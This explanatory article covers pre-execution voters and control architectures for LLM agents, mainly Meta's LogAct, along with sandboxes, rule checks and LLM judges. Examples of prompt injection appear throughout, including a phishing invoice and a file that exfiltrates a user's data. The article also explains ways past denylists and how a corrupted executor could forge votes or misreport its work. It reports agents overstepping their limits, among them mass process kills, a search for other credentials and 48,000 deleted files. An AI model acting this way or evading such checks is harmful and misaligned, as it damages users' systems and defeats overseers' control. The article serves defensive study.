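# Voters that can block an LLM agent's actions before they run, and their cost in useful work

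## Why an agent's actions are checked before they run

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where the model proposes an action, such as sending an email, deleting a file or running code, and then receives the result. A voter is a separate component that approves or rejects each proposed action before it runs. If several voters judge the same action, a decision rule combines their votes into one outcome. Voters can prevent irreversible damage, but a voter strict enough to catch most unwanted actions usually also blocks some legitimate ones, so the agent does less useful work.

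Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) reported in *LogAct*, a paper from Meta, that two voters stopped every unwanted action by one older model on the AgentDojo benchmark, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by about three percentage points.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. For example, an assistant might be able to read its user's email and send money from the user's bank account. The user types "pay the electricity bill". The harness sends this request to the model with a list of available tools, and the model outputs a request to search the inbox. The harness runs the search and adds the email it finds to the model's input. The model then outputs a request to pay the electricity company £84. The harness makes the payment and sends the confirmation to the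 model, which writes a closing message to the user.

A proposed action is one that the model has requested but the harness has not yet carried out. The example contains two, the search and the payment. *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that many harnesses run a proposed action as soon as the model produces it. With a voter, the harness holds the payment until the verdict arrives. After a rejection, no money moves and the loop continues, so the agent can try another approach, ask the user or give up.

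An agent can propose an action as a tool call or as generated code. A tool call names a function that the harness offers and fills in its values, for instance "send money" with a recipient and an amount. The developer fixes the list of functions in advance, so a voter can know what each one does and concentrate on the values. Generated code is far less restricted. The agent writes a program or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and the harness executes it. The voter has to work out everything the code would do, and a few lines can loop over a thousand files or assemble a second command while running. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the voter in the company's coding agent. When that agent writes a script and then runs it, the voter judges the contents of the script rather than the harmless-looking command that starts it.

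### Why before and not after

An agent's action changes something outside the conversation, and the change may be permanent, whereas a wrong answer usually does little harm because the user can ask again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harmful actions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0 because the user can fully reverse it. Deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

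The simplest way to undo an agent's mistakes is to save a copy of the system's state from time to time, called a checkpoint, and restore the last good copy after a failure. This can work well for a coding agent that edits files in a single project, but it fails in a shared environment. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of an agent that mistakenly starts deleting a production job on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, together with the job's telemetry, metadata and databases. Nobody can stop the agent and restore the whole environment, because the state may be too large to copy, and even a manageable copy might require halting everyone else who uses the environment. Databases log each transaction in a form that they can later reverse, but an agent's action may be an arbitrary program with no existing way to reverse it.

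According to Anthropic, during a long session inside the company, Claude Code once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs occupying hundreds of GPUs. A voter flagged the commands before they ran.

An agent's speed is another reason to check its actions before they run. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's account of losing 48,218 files from a live project to the same agent, at more than 450 files a second. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene.

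Some damage also leaves no sign that a later review could detect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested edits that an agent specified by line number, in files that shifted by one line before the edit was applied. These edits corrupted 99.1% of files and raised no error. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that when a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data to an outsider, the log records a successful, authorised request.

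### How an agent comes to propose something harmful

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. Mascellino (2026) describes an example in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, in which an invoice contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant to add a fake priority task changing a supplier's payment details. That attack still needed an employee to send the money, but an assistant with access to the bank account could send it alone. Models are vulnerable because they operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*.

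An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, through overeager actions or honest mistakes. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. The 48,000 lost files are an example. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook links for real folders and followed them into the developer's live work. The project's version history was also left unrecoverable.

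Anthropic adds a fourth cause, a model pursuing its own goal, which the company said it did not currently see in practice. The remedy is to block the action whatever the cause, but some causes are much easier to recognise than others. For example, a payment to a stranger conflicts with a request to pay the electricity company, but an overeager action serves the user's real goal, so the voter has to judge how much the user had permitted. AgentDojo contains only prompt injections, so the LogAct result offers no direct evidence about overeager actions or honest mistakes.

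### Counting the errors

A voter produces a false positive when it blocks an action that should have run, and a false negative when it approves an action it should have blocked. In the invented example below, the email and banking assistant proposes ten actions while working on five tasks from the user. In two of those tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in the inbox.

| User's task | Proposed action | Should it run? | Vote | Outcome |
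|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill | Open the bill | Yes | Approve | Correct |
| | Pay the electricity company | Yes | Approve | Correct |
| Send the accountant the March invoices | Find the invoices | Yes | Approve | Correct |
| | Email them to the accountant's new address | Yes | Reject | False positive |
| Clear out old newsletters | List the newsletters | Yes | Approve | Correct |
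| | Delete them | Yes | Approve | Correct |
| Summarise today's email (attack) | Open the inbox | Yes | Approve | Correct |
| | Send £500 to the attacker | No | Reject | Correct |
| Check whether a refund arrived (attack) | Open the refund email | Yes | Approve | Correct |
| | Forward a bank security code to the attacker | No | Approve | False negative |

Eight of the ten actions should have run, and the voter blocked one of them, a false-positive rate of 12.5%. The other two should not have run, and the voter let one through, a false-negative rate of 50%.

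Benchmarks often count whole tasks instead of single actions. Debenedetti and colleagues define benign utility as the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The table has three such tasks. The invoices never reached the accountant, so benign utility is 2 in 3, or 67%, unless the agent finds another way to send them. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, here 1 in 2.

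The two ways of counting can give very different results. In the table, one wrongful block among eight legitimate actions made a third of the ordinary tasks fail, but none would have failed if the agent had recovered from the block. Agents also fail tasks when no voter interferes. When Debenedetti and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, the models of the day solved fewer than 66% of its tasks with no attack present. The useful work lost to a voter is therefore benign utility without it minus benign utility with it. ASR should also be compared with and without the voter, because an attack can fail when the model ignores the planted text, leaving the voter nothing to block.

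Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other, as Althoubi's work on shell commands illustrates. The task was to catch invalid commands, which are easier to define than harmful ones. A check that ran before each command caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Its most basic parts, which examined the syntax and the program that the command called, caught half of all errors with no false positives. A voter with no false positives is therefore possible, but it would miss many errors. Every false positive came from the part that examined the command's options, because it relied on the programs' help texts, which were incomplete.

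### Training, input filters and sandboxes

Developers have other defences against harmful actions, and each works at a different point in the loop.

Training makes an agent less likely to propose a bad action but leaves it just as able to carry one out. It has become very effective against prompt injection. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026, planted instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in an average of 0.09% of attempts, with the voter and other extra safeguards switched off. However, the attackers had tuned their texts against an earlier model, and repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. On a different benchmark, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 on single attempts and around 5–6% after a hundred adaptive ones. These results weaken the case for voters as a defence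 of the newest models against injection. They weaken the case based on overeager actions much less, since nobody had attacked the agent that tried to kill processes on two thousand pods.

An input filter examines what the agent reads. Anthropic runs one alongside the voter in Claude Code. It scans web pages, files and other tool results, and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an injection before the agent sees it. Attackers disguise injections in many ways, including the invisible lettering, encoded data and zero-width characters that Mascellino lists. A more fundamental problem, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that detection and training both try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. A voter can avoid part of this problem, because a payment to an unknown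 account is suspicious whatever the email said. An input filter also cannot prevent an honest mistake, where the agent has read nothing hostile.

A sandbox limits what any action can reach. It may confine the agent to one folder, cut off the network or keep passwords out of range. If credentials never enter the sandbox, no action can leak them, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. Anthropic contrasts supervising what an agent does with supervising what it is able to do. A sandbox's limits are firm, while a voter's judgement is only probably correct. But a sandbox can't distinguish legitimate from malicious uses of the access it allows. An assistant that pays bills must be able to reach the bank, and a sandbox that allows those payments also allows an attacker's, unless somebody has listed every acceptable payee in advance.

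A sandbox can be too blunt to stop an attack, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot function without them. A third party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers, which the sandbox allowed, as designed. Anthropic then tightened the boundary to accept only the session's own key. A voter might have blocked the upload because the user had never asked for it.

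In practice, developers combine the two. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, commands that can run inside the sandbox run without review, and only requests to cross its boundary go to a separate reviewing agent (OpenAI, *Auto-review* documentation). This avoids delaying routine work, but the reviewer never sees harm done inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected 7. A voter that wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate requests, the rate Althoubi measured for shell commands, would have stopped about 70 of those 720 actions, ten times as many as OpenAI's reviewer did.

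## How proposing, voting, deciding and executing are kept apart

However accurate a voter is, it gives no protection if the agent can act without waiting for the vote, forge a vote or rewrite the voter. An ordinary harness leaves room for all of this, because one program queries the model, checks the proposed action and runs it. When the action is generated code, the code may be able to alter the program that has just checked it. LogAct, the system that Balakrishnan and colleagues built at Meta, divides the work among separate components:

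- The Driver sends the conversation to the language model and extracts a proposed action from the reply. LogAct's term for a proposed action is an intention.
- Each voter approves or rejects the intention.
- The Decider applies the decision rule to the votes and either commits the intention or aborts it.
- The Executor runs committed intentions and reports the results.

The components communicate through a shared log instead of calling one another. Each one adds its own entries and reads the ones it needs.

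### The shared log

The log is an ordered list of entries that components can add to but not edit, and each agent has its own. An entry holds its position in the list, the time, and a payload of a stated type, such as an intention or a vote. The log offers four operations:

- *Append* adds an entry at the end and returns its position.
- *Read* returns the entries between two positions.
- *Tail* returns the current end of the log.
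- *Poll* waits until an entry of a requested type appears, so the Executor can stay idle until there is a commit.

The types also control access. An administrator can allow a voter only to read intentions and append votes. If code running in the Executor tries to append a vote, the log rejects it.

Databases have long used write-ahead logging, which records changes before making them. LogAct follows the same order but does not use the databases' recovery method, which does not work for arbitrary programs. It also requires the log to contain a commit as well as the intention before the Executor may act.

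### Deleting a file

Suppose a user writes "Delete drafts/march-old.docx", and the decision rule requires approval from both a rule-based voter and a voter that uses an LLM. The deletion produces these entries, in order:

| Entry type | Content | Written by | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The user's request | The user | Driver |
| Inference output | The model's reply | Driver | Driver, and voters if permitted |
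| Intention | Delete drafts/march-old.docx | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Approve | Rule-based voter | Decider, and other voters if permitted |
| Vote | Approve | LLM voter | Decider, and other voters if permitted |
| Commit | Go ahead with the deletion | Decider | Executor |
| Result | The file is gone | Executor | Driver |

The Driver waits for the result before requesting another step from the model, so a correctly working agent has at most one intention in progress.

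If the LLM voter had rejected the deletion, the Decider would have written an abort instead of a commit. The Executor would have had nothing to run, and the Driver would have read the abort and returned to the model. The Driver does not read votes, so a voter's reasons can reach the model only if the Decider copies them into the abort. Otherwise, the model receives no explanation of what was wrong with its proposal.

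Other agents can also send mail, and it can arrive at any time. If the Driver is waiting for a result, it holds new mail until the next call to the model. A message such as "stop, wrong file" would therefore not by itself cancel a deletion already awaiting votes.

Besides aborts and the types in the table, the log has inference input entries, which record what the model received, and policy entries, which change the settings of voters and other components.

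The sequence of votes followed by a commit or an abort resembles atomic commit, a method for database transactions that span several machines. In its common two-phase form, each machine votes on whether it can make its part of the change, and the transaction goes ahead only if all of them vote to commit. A machine that has voted to commit must then be able to do so (*The Computer System Trail*, 2026). Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Gray and Lamport's *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2006) for versions that tolerate failures. LogAct's voters instead judge whether the action is acceptable, and the decision rule need not require them all to agree. Their approval also doesn't guarantee that the environment will stay the same until the action runs.

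### Decoupled and pluggable voters

LogAct's voters are decoupled from the rest of the agent and can run as separate processes or on separate machines, with their own identities and permissions. Each identity is a credential that the log can check, so a component cannot pass as a voter just by writing an entry that looks like a vote.

An administrator can also add, replace or reconfigure voters while the agent runs, through policy entries. One entry might instruct an LLM voter to "allow files in /tmp to be deleted", and another might add a file pattern to the list that a rule-based voter accepts. A policy entry can also change the decision rule, for instance from following the first vote to requiring a particular combination of voters. Every component reads the change at the same position in the log, so two copies of the Decider cannot apply different rules to the same votes.

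Policy entries must come from privileged administrators. An agent that could write them could bypass the voters with a single entry that switches the Decider to the *on_by_default* rule. Under that rule, the Decider commits every intention without waiting for votes.

### Contact with language models

Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the user's request, the model's output and the contents of the environment may all be harmful. They sort the components by how much contact each one has with language models:

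- **No contact.** A voter based on fixed rules, a simulator or an analysis of the code never uses a model. Planted instructions cannot persuade it, although its rules may still be wrong.
- **Text only.** The Driver and LLM voters exchange text with a model but do not run code from it. Hostile text can mislead them into a bad proposal or a bad vote.
- **Running code.** The Executor runs what the model wrote. Harmful code can do anything that the Executor's access allows.

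Components that have no contact with a model, or only exchange text with one, belong on a protected tier that the Executor cannot reach. The Executor runs in a sandbox with access only to the production systems it needs for its work. All components can reach the log, within their permissions.

By default, LogAct bars LLM voters from reading the environment directly, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. This protection is incomplete, because an LLM voter still has to read at least the proposed action, and the model's own output may contain text that misleads another model. LogAct therefore allows rule-based and LLM voters to judge the same intention.

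### Consistency, Safety and Enforced-Safety

The paper defines three properties that distinguish a mistaken vote from a failure in the surrounding system. Let L = ⟨I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ⟩ be the committed intentions in order, and Lₖ the first k of them. E₀ is the initial state of the environment, and Eₖ is its actual state after the Executor is supposed to have run Lₖ. run(Lₖ, E₀) is the state that would result from executing those intentions exactly as written.

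**Consistency** holds if Eₖ = run(Lₖ, E₀) for every k ≤ n. This means the environment always matches the result of running the log from the starting state. If the only committed action in the log is the deletion of one draft, that draft is gone and nothing else has changed.

**Safety** depends on a set of invariants, S, which a person such as an administrator supplies. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step, such as "the final March report exists". The log is safe if run(Lₖ, E₀) satisfies every invariant in S for every k ≤ n. The definition assumes that the environment satisfied S at the start.

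**Enforced-Safety** is Safety with S replaced by S̃, the conditions that the voters actually enforce. Voters make mistakes, so S̃ only approximates S. Suppose S requires the agent to preserve both the final report and the spreadsheet behind it, but the voters protect only the report. An approved deletion of the spreadsheet then violates Safety but not Enforced-Safety.

Consistency and Safety together imply that the real environment satisfies S at every step. Safety of the log alone is not enough, because the Executor may have done something other than what the log records. LogAct's architecture can help ensure that the voters' judgements take effect, but how closely S̃ matches S depends on the voters themselves.

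### After a wrong approval

The damage from a wrongly approved action depends on which parts of the system it can change:

| What the action changes | What fails | Example | Does isolating the voters and Decider prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the environment | Safety | It deletes the spreadsheet | No |
| The Executor itself | Consistency | The Executor begins reporting work it has not done | No |
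| The voters or the Decider | Enforced-Safety, for later actions too | A replacement voter approves everything | Yes |

Balakrishnan and colleagues expect most wrong approvals to affect only the environment. They call this the benign case because one mistake need not lead to another, but they acknowledge that voters with very poor judgement could still let an agent delete an entire production system. Better voters and a tighter sandbox both reduce the risk, though a tighter sandbox also prevents some useful work.

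An action that changes the Executor is harder to contain. The altered Executor might report a deletion that never happened, or use its access to delete files without waiting for a commit. The log would look correct, but an auditor could in principle discover the problem by comparing it with the environment.

Distributed systems have long used this kind of audit. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each machine kept a tamper-evident record of its messages. Other machines replayed the record through a trusted copy of the software and exposed any machine that had deviated from that software. *PeerReview* warned that accountability was not enough where faults could not be reversed, such as deleting every copy of a file or dispensing cash. LogAct keeps the trusted log and the trusted checkers but checks each action before it runs. A corrupted Executor can evade that check,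 so an audit afterwards is still useful.

A classical alternative is to run several copies of a component and accept what the non-faulty copies agree on. Tolerating F arbitrarily faulty copies takes 3F + 1 copies in total, so tolerating one faulty agent would take four agents. The LogAct paper rejects this as too expensive and argues that there is no reasonable basis for assuming how many of the agents would misbehave.

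A more direct remedy is to deny the Executor the credentials for irreversible actions. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, give such a credential only to a small trusted program, the commit adapter. Before it merges code or publishes an article, the adapter checks that an approval record exists for that exact item, under the current policy and by the route the workflow took. They argue that a log entry reading "Alice approved" is too vague because it does not identify what she approved. A corrupted agent process could then stop an action but not perform one without approval. The evidence so far comes from synthetic plans and replays of 271,035 recorded cases, not live use. The design also depends on keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal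 commands with the user's credentials within reach.

The worst thing a wrongly approved action could do is change the voters or the Decider, because everything after it could then be approved too. LogAct prevents this by running the voters and the Decider on infrastructure that the Executor cannot reach, under different identities. The Executor therefore cannot modify a voter's program, and it lacks permission to append votes or commits in a voter's or the Decider's name. The isolation also has to cover the voters' configuration and credentials, because a voter on a separate machine offers little protection if the Executor can read the password that the voter uses to write votes.

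### Approvals that go out of date

The definitions above assume that only the Executor changes the environment. In practice, people, scheduled jobs and other agents change it too, possibly between the vote and the action.

Balakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a register, a stored number that must never fall below zero. Suppose it holds 1 and the agent proposes to subtract 1. A voter reads the register, finds that the result would be 0 and approves. Before the Executor acts, another program subtracts 1. The agent's subtraction then leaves the register at −1, although the voter's check was correct at the time.

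The voter can instead judge the action's logic. It can reject a plain subtraction and approve code that locks the register, subtracts 1 only if the value is still at least 1, and releases the lock. That code preserves the invariant whatever value the register holds when the code runs.

The formal properties change to match. Let Êₖ be the real state of the environment just before intention Iₖ runs. Safety now requires that if Êₖ satisfies S, then run(Iₖ, Êₖ) also satisfies S. Other programs may break an invariant on their own, but the agent must never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

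Agents' tasks often leave room for this kind of error. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that required at least two tool calls. The error could have occurred in 56 of them, because the agent read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it had not changed. In the Slack tasks, the average gap between the two calls was 1.70 seconds, which fell to 0.07 seconds when the researchers fused the calls into a single operation. A voter lengthens the gap because it takes time to reach a verdict.

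Approvals, like facts, can become outdated. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action that ran. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example when someone rewrote an approved script. Santos-Grueiro proposes a final check at the service that makes the change permanent. The service confirms that a current approval covers the exact action and that the facts it depends on still hold, in the same indivisible step as the change.

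In one experiment, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result after their permission to publish had been silently withdrawn. A service that checked only whether the published item had changed let all 12 attempts through. With the final check, none succeeded. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent then published to a test environment, which its instructions had named as a fallback and for which it had separate permission. The check added less than a millisecond on average. However, it works only for actions that pass through a service built to perform it, which excludes arbitrary shell commands on a user's laptop. The policy must also list every fact that matters.

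### When a component fails

If a voter crashes and the decision rule needs its vote, the Decider writes neither a commit nor an abort, so the action does not run and the agent makes no progress. LogAct's decision rules refer to types of voter, so any other voter of the same type can take over. A restarted voter loads its last saved state and catches up by reading the log. An administrator could also let the agent continue by switching the decision rule to *on_by_default*. The log would still record every action before it runs, but nothing would block a bad one.

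The Decider can recover the same way a voter does. Two Deciders can safely run at once because both read the same votes and reach the same decision, and the Executor ignores the duplicate commit.

This approach comes from replicated state machines, in which several computers apply the same commands in the same order and so hold the same state. A shared log is an established way to supply that order. Balakrishnan, Shen and colleagues, in *Log-structured Protocols in Delos*, used one at Facebook to support several kinds of storage service. In Delos, the state machines sharing a log were independent, whereas LogAct splits a single agent into components that share a log.

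Two Drivers would be a problem because each would propose its own actions, so a new Driver first writes a policy entry declaring that it is in charge. If that entry is at position 9 and an intention from the old Driver is at position 10, every component ignores the intention.

Under this procedure, a Driver that may write the policy entry putting itself in charge could also write one that changes the decision rule, because the log's interface has a single policy type and its permissions apply to whole types. An implementation would need a finer check to prevent this. The paper reserves policy entries for privileged administrators but does not explain how a Driver fits that restriction.

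The Executor cannot recover by replaying the log, since a replay could pay a bill twice. When it restarts, it writes a special result to notify the Driver of the interruption. The model then proposes actions to inspect the environment and to finish or undo the interrupted work. These proposals go through the voters like any others, which matters because cleaning up after a half-finished deletion could itself be destructive.

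Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a job that computed checksums, short codes that identify a file's contents, for 2,000 folders. They stopped one unusually slow run after 1,184 folders. A second agent read the intentions in the first agent's log, found and replaced the code that caused the delay, and processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The second agent's log shows that all its actions ran under *on_by_default*, so the test showed that the log is useful for recovery but involved no voters.

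No log can remove all doubt about an interrupted action. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness that also records every effect before starting it. Only one process writes to an agent's log, and computer-checked proofs cover several properties of the code, including that its default settings always send certain irreversible actions to review. A crash can still happen after an effect but before its result is recorded, so the log may not show, for example, whether a payment has left the account. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach a unique key to each request so that a service that supports such keys can recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice.

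### Three implementations

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected LogAct to two existing harnesses and built a third from scratch:

| Harness | How LogAct is connected | Agent's history in the log | Voters separate from the Executor | Driver separate from the Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hooks that run before each action | Limited | Yes | No |
| An internal Meta harness | Edits to the source code | Full | Yes | No |
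| LogClaw, written in Rust | Built around the log | Full | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's source could not be edited, so LogAct uses its hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at set points. The LogAct hook writes the proposed action to the log and waits for an answer before the action proceeds. In the internal harness, log operations could be inserted wherever they were needed, and every type of entry reached the log. Both harnesses still run an ordinary loop that imitates LogAct's separate stages. In LogClaw, each component waits for its own types of entry and responds to them, so the Driver and the Executor can run separately.

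The log can be stored in memory, in a local SQLite database or in a remote database. A log in memory disappears if its process crashes, and a local database survives a restart but not the permanent loss of the machine. The log takes up little space. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, including 70 kilobytes of the harness's initial instructions to the model.

In the hook-based version, if a Claude Code hook crashes, cannot start or times out (usually after ten minutes), the action normally continues to the ordinary permission checks, according to Anthropic's current documentation. A hook waiting for a crashed voter could therefore time out and the action could go ahead, whereas in LogAct's own design a missing vote stops the agent. Since version 2.1.295, developers can make such failures stop the action by setting the hook's *onFailure* option to "block".

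Claude Code also lets one hook's denial outweigh any number of approvals from other hooks. A decision rule that needs only one approving voter would therefore not work if each voter had its own hook, so the Decider has to combine the votes first and return a single answer. One advantage of hooks is that Claude Code tells the model why an action was denied, which may help it find an acceptable alternative.

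The paper's experiments mainly used Claude Code, with the internal harness for subordinate agents. The voters and the Decider ran in separate processes from the Executor, but the Driver ran alongside it. Harmful code in the Executor might therefore have been able to alter the Driver and, through it, the proposals and model replies in the log. The voters would still have judged each proposal, but a false account of the agent's earlier work could have misled an LLM voter. Separate processes are also a weaker barrier than the separate infrastructure the design calls for. AgentDojo's attacks take place in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments and do not target the voters' processes, so the benchmark tested the voters' judgement but not whether the isolation would withstand an attack.

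## What a voter can be, and what it should be allowed to see

Isolation ensures that a vote takes effect, but the vote's accuracy depends on how the voter decides and what information it has. A voter can be as simple as a list of forbidden commands or as complex as a second language model. Simple voters use little compute and are predictable, while complex ones can take account of what the user wanted but make mistakes that are harder to foresee.

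### Fixed rules, symbolic checks and static analysis

The simplest voter compares the text of an action with a list. A denylist blocks any action that matches an entry, and an allowlist blocks any action that does not. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can deny the command "rails credentials", which opens a web application's stored secrets, and the harness will block it every time.

Lists work badly when the same action can be written in different ways. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses "git -C folder push", which also uploads code. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) describes a more dangerous command, which stores the name of the delete program in a variable and then calls the variable. Yang's system rewrites disguised commands into plain ones before comparing them with 170 rules. It reached the right verdict in 96.7% of 630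 scenarios, and in about 93% of those with disguised shell commands. Yang had patched the rules before this test and does not present the scenarios as unseen, so new disguises may get past them more often.

A symbolic check tests the values in a tool call against a condition written in code. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the check can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. The wording of the request doesn't affect the result, which helps against attackers. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, uses structural checks for this reason, arguing that defences that look for the surface form of an attack are fragile. Symbolic checks work poorly when the condition depends on meaning. If the airline's policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, code can block the payment, but it cannot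 tell whether "this delay ruined my holiday, what will you do about it?" counts as asking.

Static analysis examines code without running it to work out which operations the code could perform and on what data. It could distinguish the safe and unsafe subtractions in the earlier register example. It works less well when the code's effect depends on data that exists only once the code runs, as when a script downloads a list of files and then deletes them. The voter must then either approve code whose effect is unknown or block code that may be harmless. One mode of Claude Code lets the agent edit project files freely, but Anthropic notes that a PowerShell command to write "It's done" to a notes file can still trigger a request for approval. The apostrophe gives the text two possible readings, and the harness cannot determine in advance which one will apply.

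### Guard models and LLM judges

A guard model, such as the well-known Llama Guard, is a language model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. A guard model should do well on an email that threatens someone, because the harm is in the wording. It is less suited to a command that deletes every file on a computer. Yang argues that Llama Guard's verdict on such a command depends on the surrounding text, when the important fact is that the deletion can't be undone.

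Trained voters can also read the internal activity of the agent's model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that do this just before a tool call. One probe estimates whether the agent needs a tool, and another estimates the risk. The harness then allows the call, sends it for review or blocks it. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have.

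A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives instructions, some evidence and the proposed action, and returns a verdict. The voter in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is one. Its prompt, written in ordinary prose, explains how to work out what an action would really do and how to interpret the user's permission. It also contains more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions and a description of the systems the user trusts.

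This flexibility helps when no one has anticipated the exact action. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier caught the agent trying to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier does worse when a vague request resembles permission. "Clean up the PR" asks the agent to tidy a proposed set of code changes, but it does not clearly authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the branch's history. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a request like this as consent.

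The choice of model matters too. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested whether judges could tell an attacker's planted tool calls from those the user had requested. GPT-4o could not do so reliably, while GPT-5 and Claude scored between 0.97 and 1.00. GPT-4o came close to the study's performance ceiling once the researchers told it what the planted instruction was, so its main weakness was recognising the attack. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. LogAct's LLM voter ran on the same 2024 model as the agent it judged, and a current model might well make better use of the same evidence.

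### How much rules can cover

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how much of a policy can be enforced in code. They first reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents that use tools. In 61% of them, the agent received no security or safety rules. Another 24% gave only broad goals that a programmer cannot turn into a check, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

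The researchers therefore studied three benchmarks for narrow jobs: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. The first two came with written policies, and the researchers used language models to generate one for the third. They then asked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce each requirement. Four were simple:

- checking the values in a tool call
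- restricting the format of the agent's output
- requiring a fixed confirmation from the user
- showing a prewritten response

The other two, enforcing the order of actions and controlling where information could flow, take more work to build.

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Only five of the 93 needed either of the more complex mechanisms. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, common sense and fixed sequences of steps, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's. Stricter wording can sometimes make a requirement enforceable. For example, the airline could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". However, a customer who asked to be "paid back for the trouble" would then get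 no compensation.

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks. The full policy was in the agent's instructions in both cases.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
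| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero because the checks rejected every call that broke an implemented rule. Without checks, the violation rate was 62% on a separate set of medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to provoke violations.

More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The airline gains were not statistically significant, and the two-point gain for GPT-5 is one task out of 50. The medical gain is also smaller when compared with the benchmark's original design, where the agent had two generic web tools and completed 64% of tasks. Even so, there is no sign that the checks reduced the number of tasks completed. Hong and colleagues suggest that each block prevented a wrong outcome and came with an error message that named the broken rule, so the agent could try something else.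 In LogAct, by contrast, the model receives a voter's reasons only if the Decider passes them on.

Balakrishnan and colleagues created the rules for LogAct's rule-based voter by having an LLM examine the target model's runs on the benchmark. Hong and colleagues started instead from policies on what the agent could and could not do, so their result on useful work may not apply to rules derived from past behaviour.

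Coding agents are much harder to cover with rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write standing instructions for Claude Code. An LLM identified 870 security rules in the files and looked for a built-in control that could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. Under the strictest standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule, only 4.4% of the rules had a match. Looser standards raised the figure to about 16%.

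Claude Code has a built-in control that matches the rule "Commit and push only when asked", because it can request approval whenever the agent runs those commands. It has none for "Never commit secrets", because the built-in controls check commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. Another common obstacle is that a control cannot express a rule's condition. For example, a developer can block the command that publishes a software package, but cannot make an exception for "when cutting a release".

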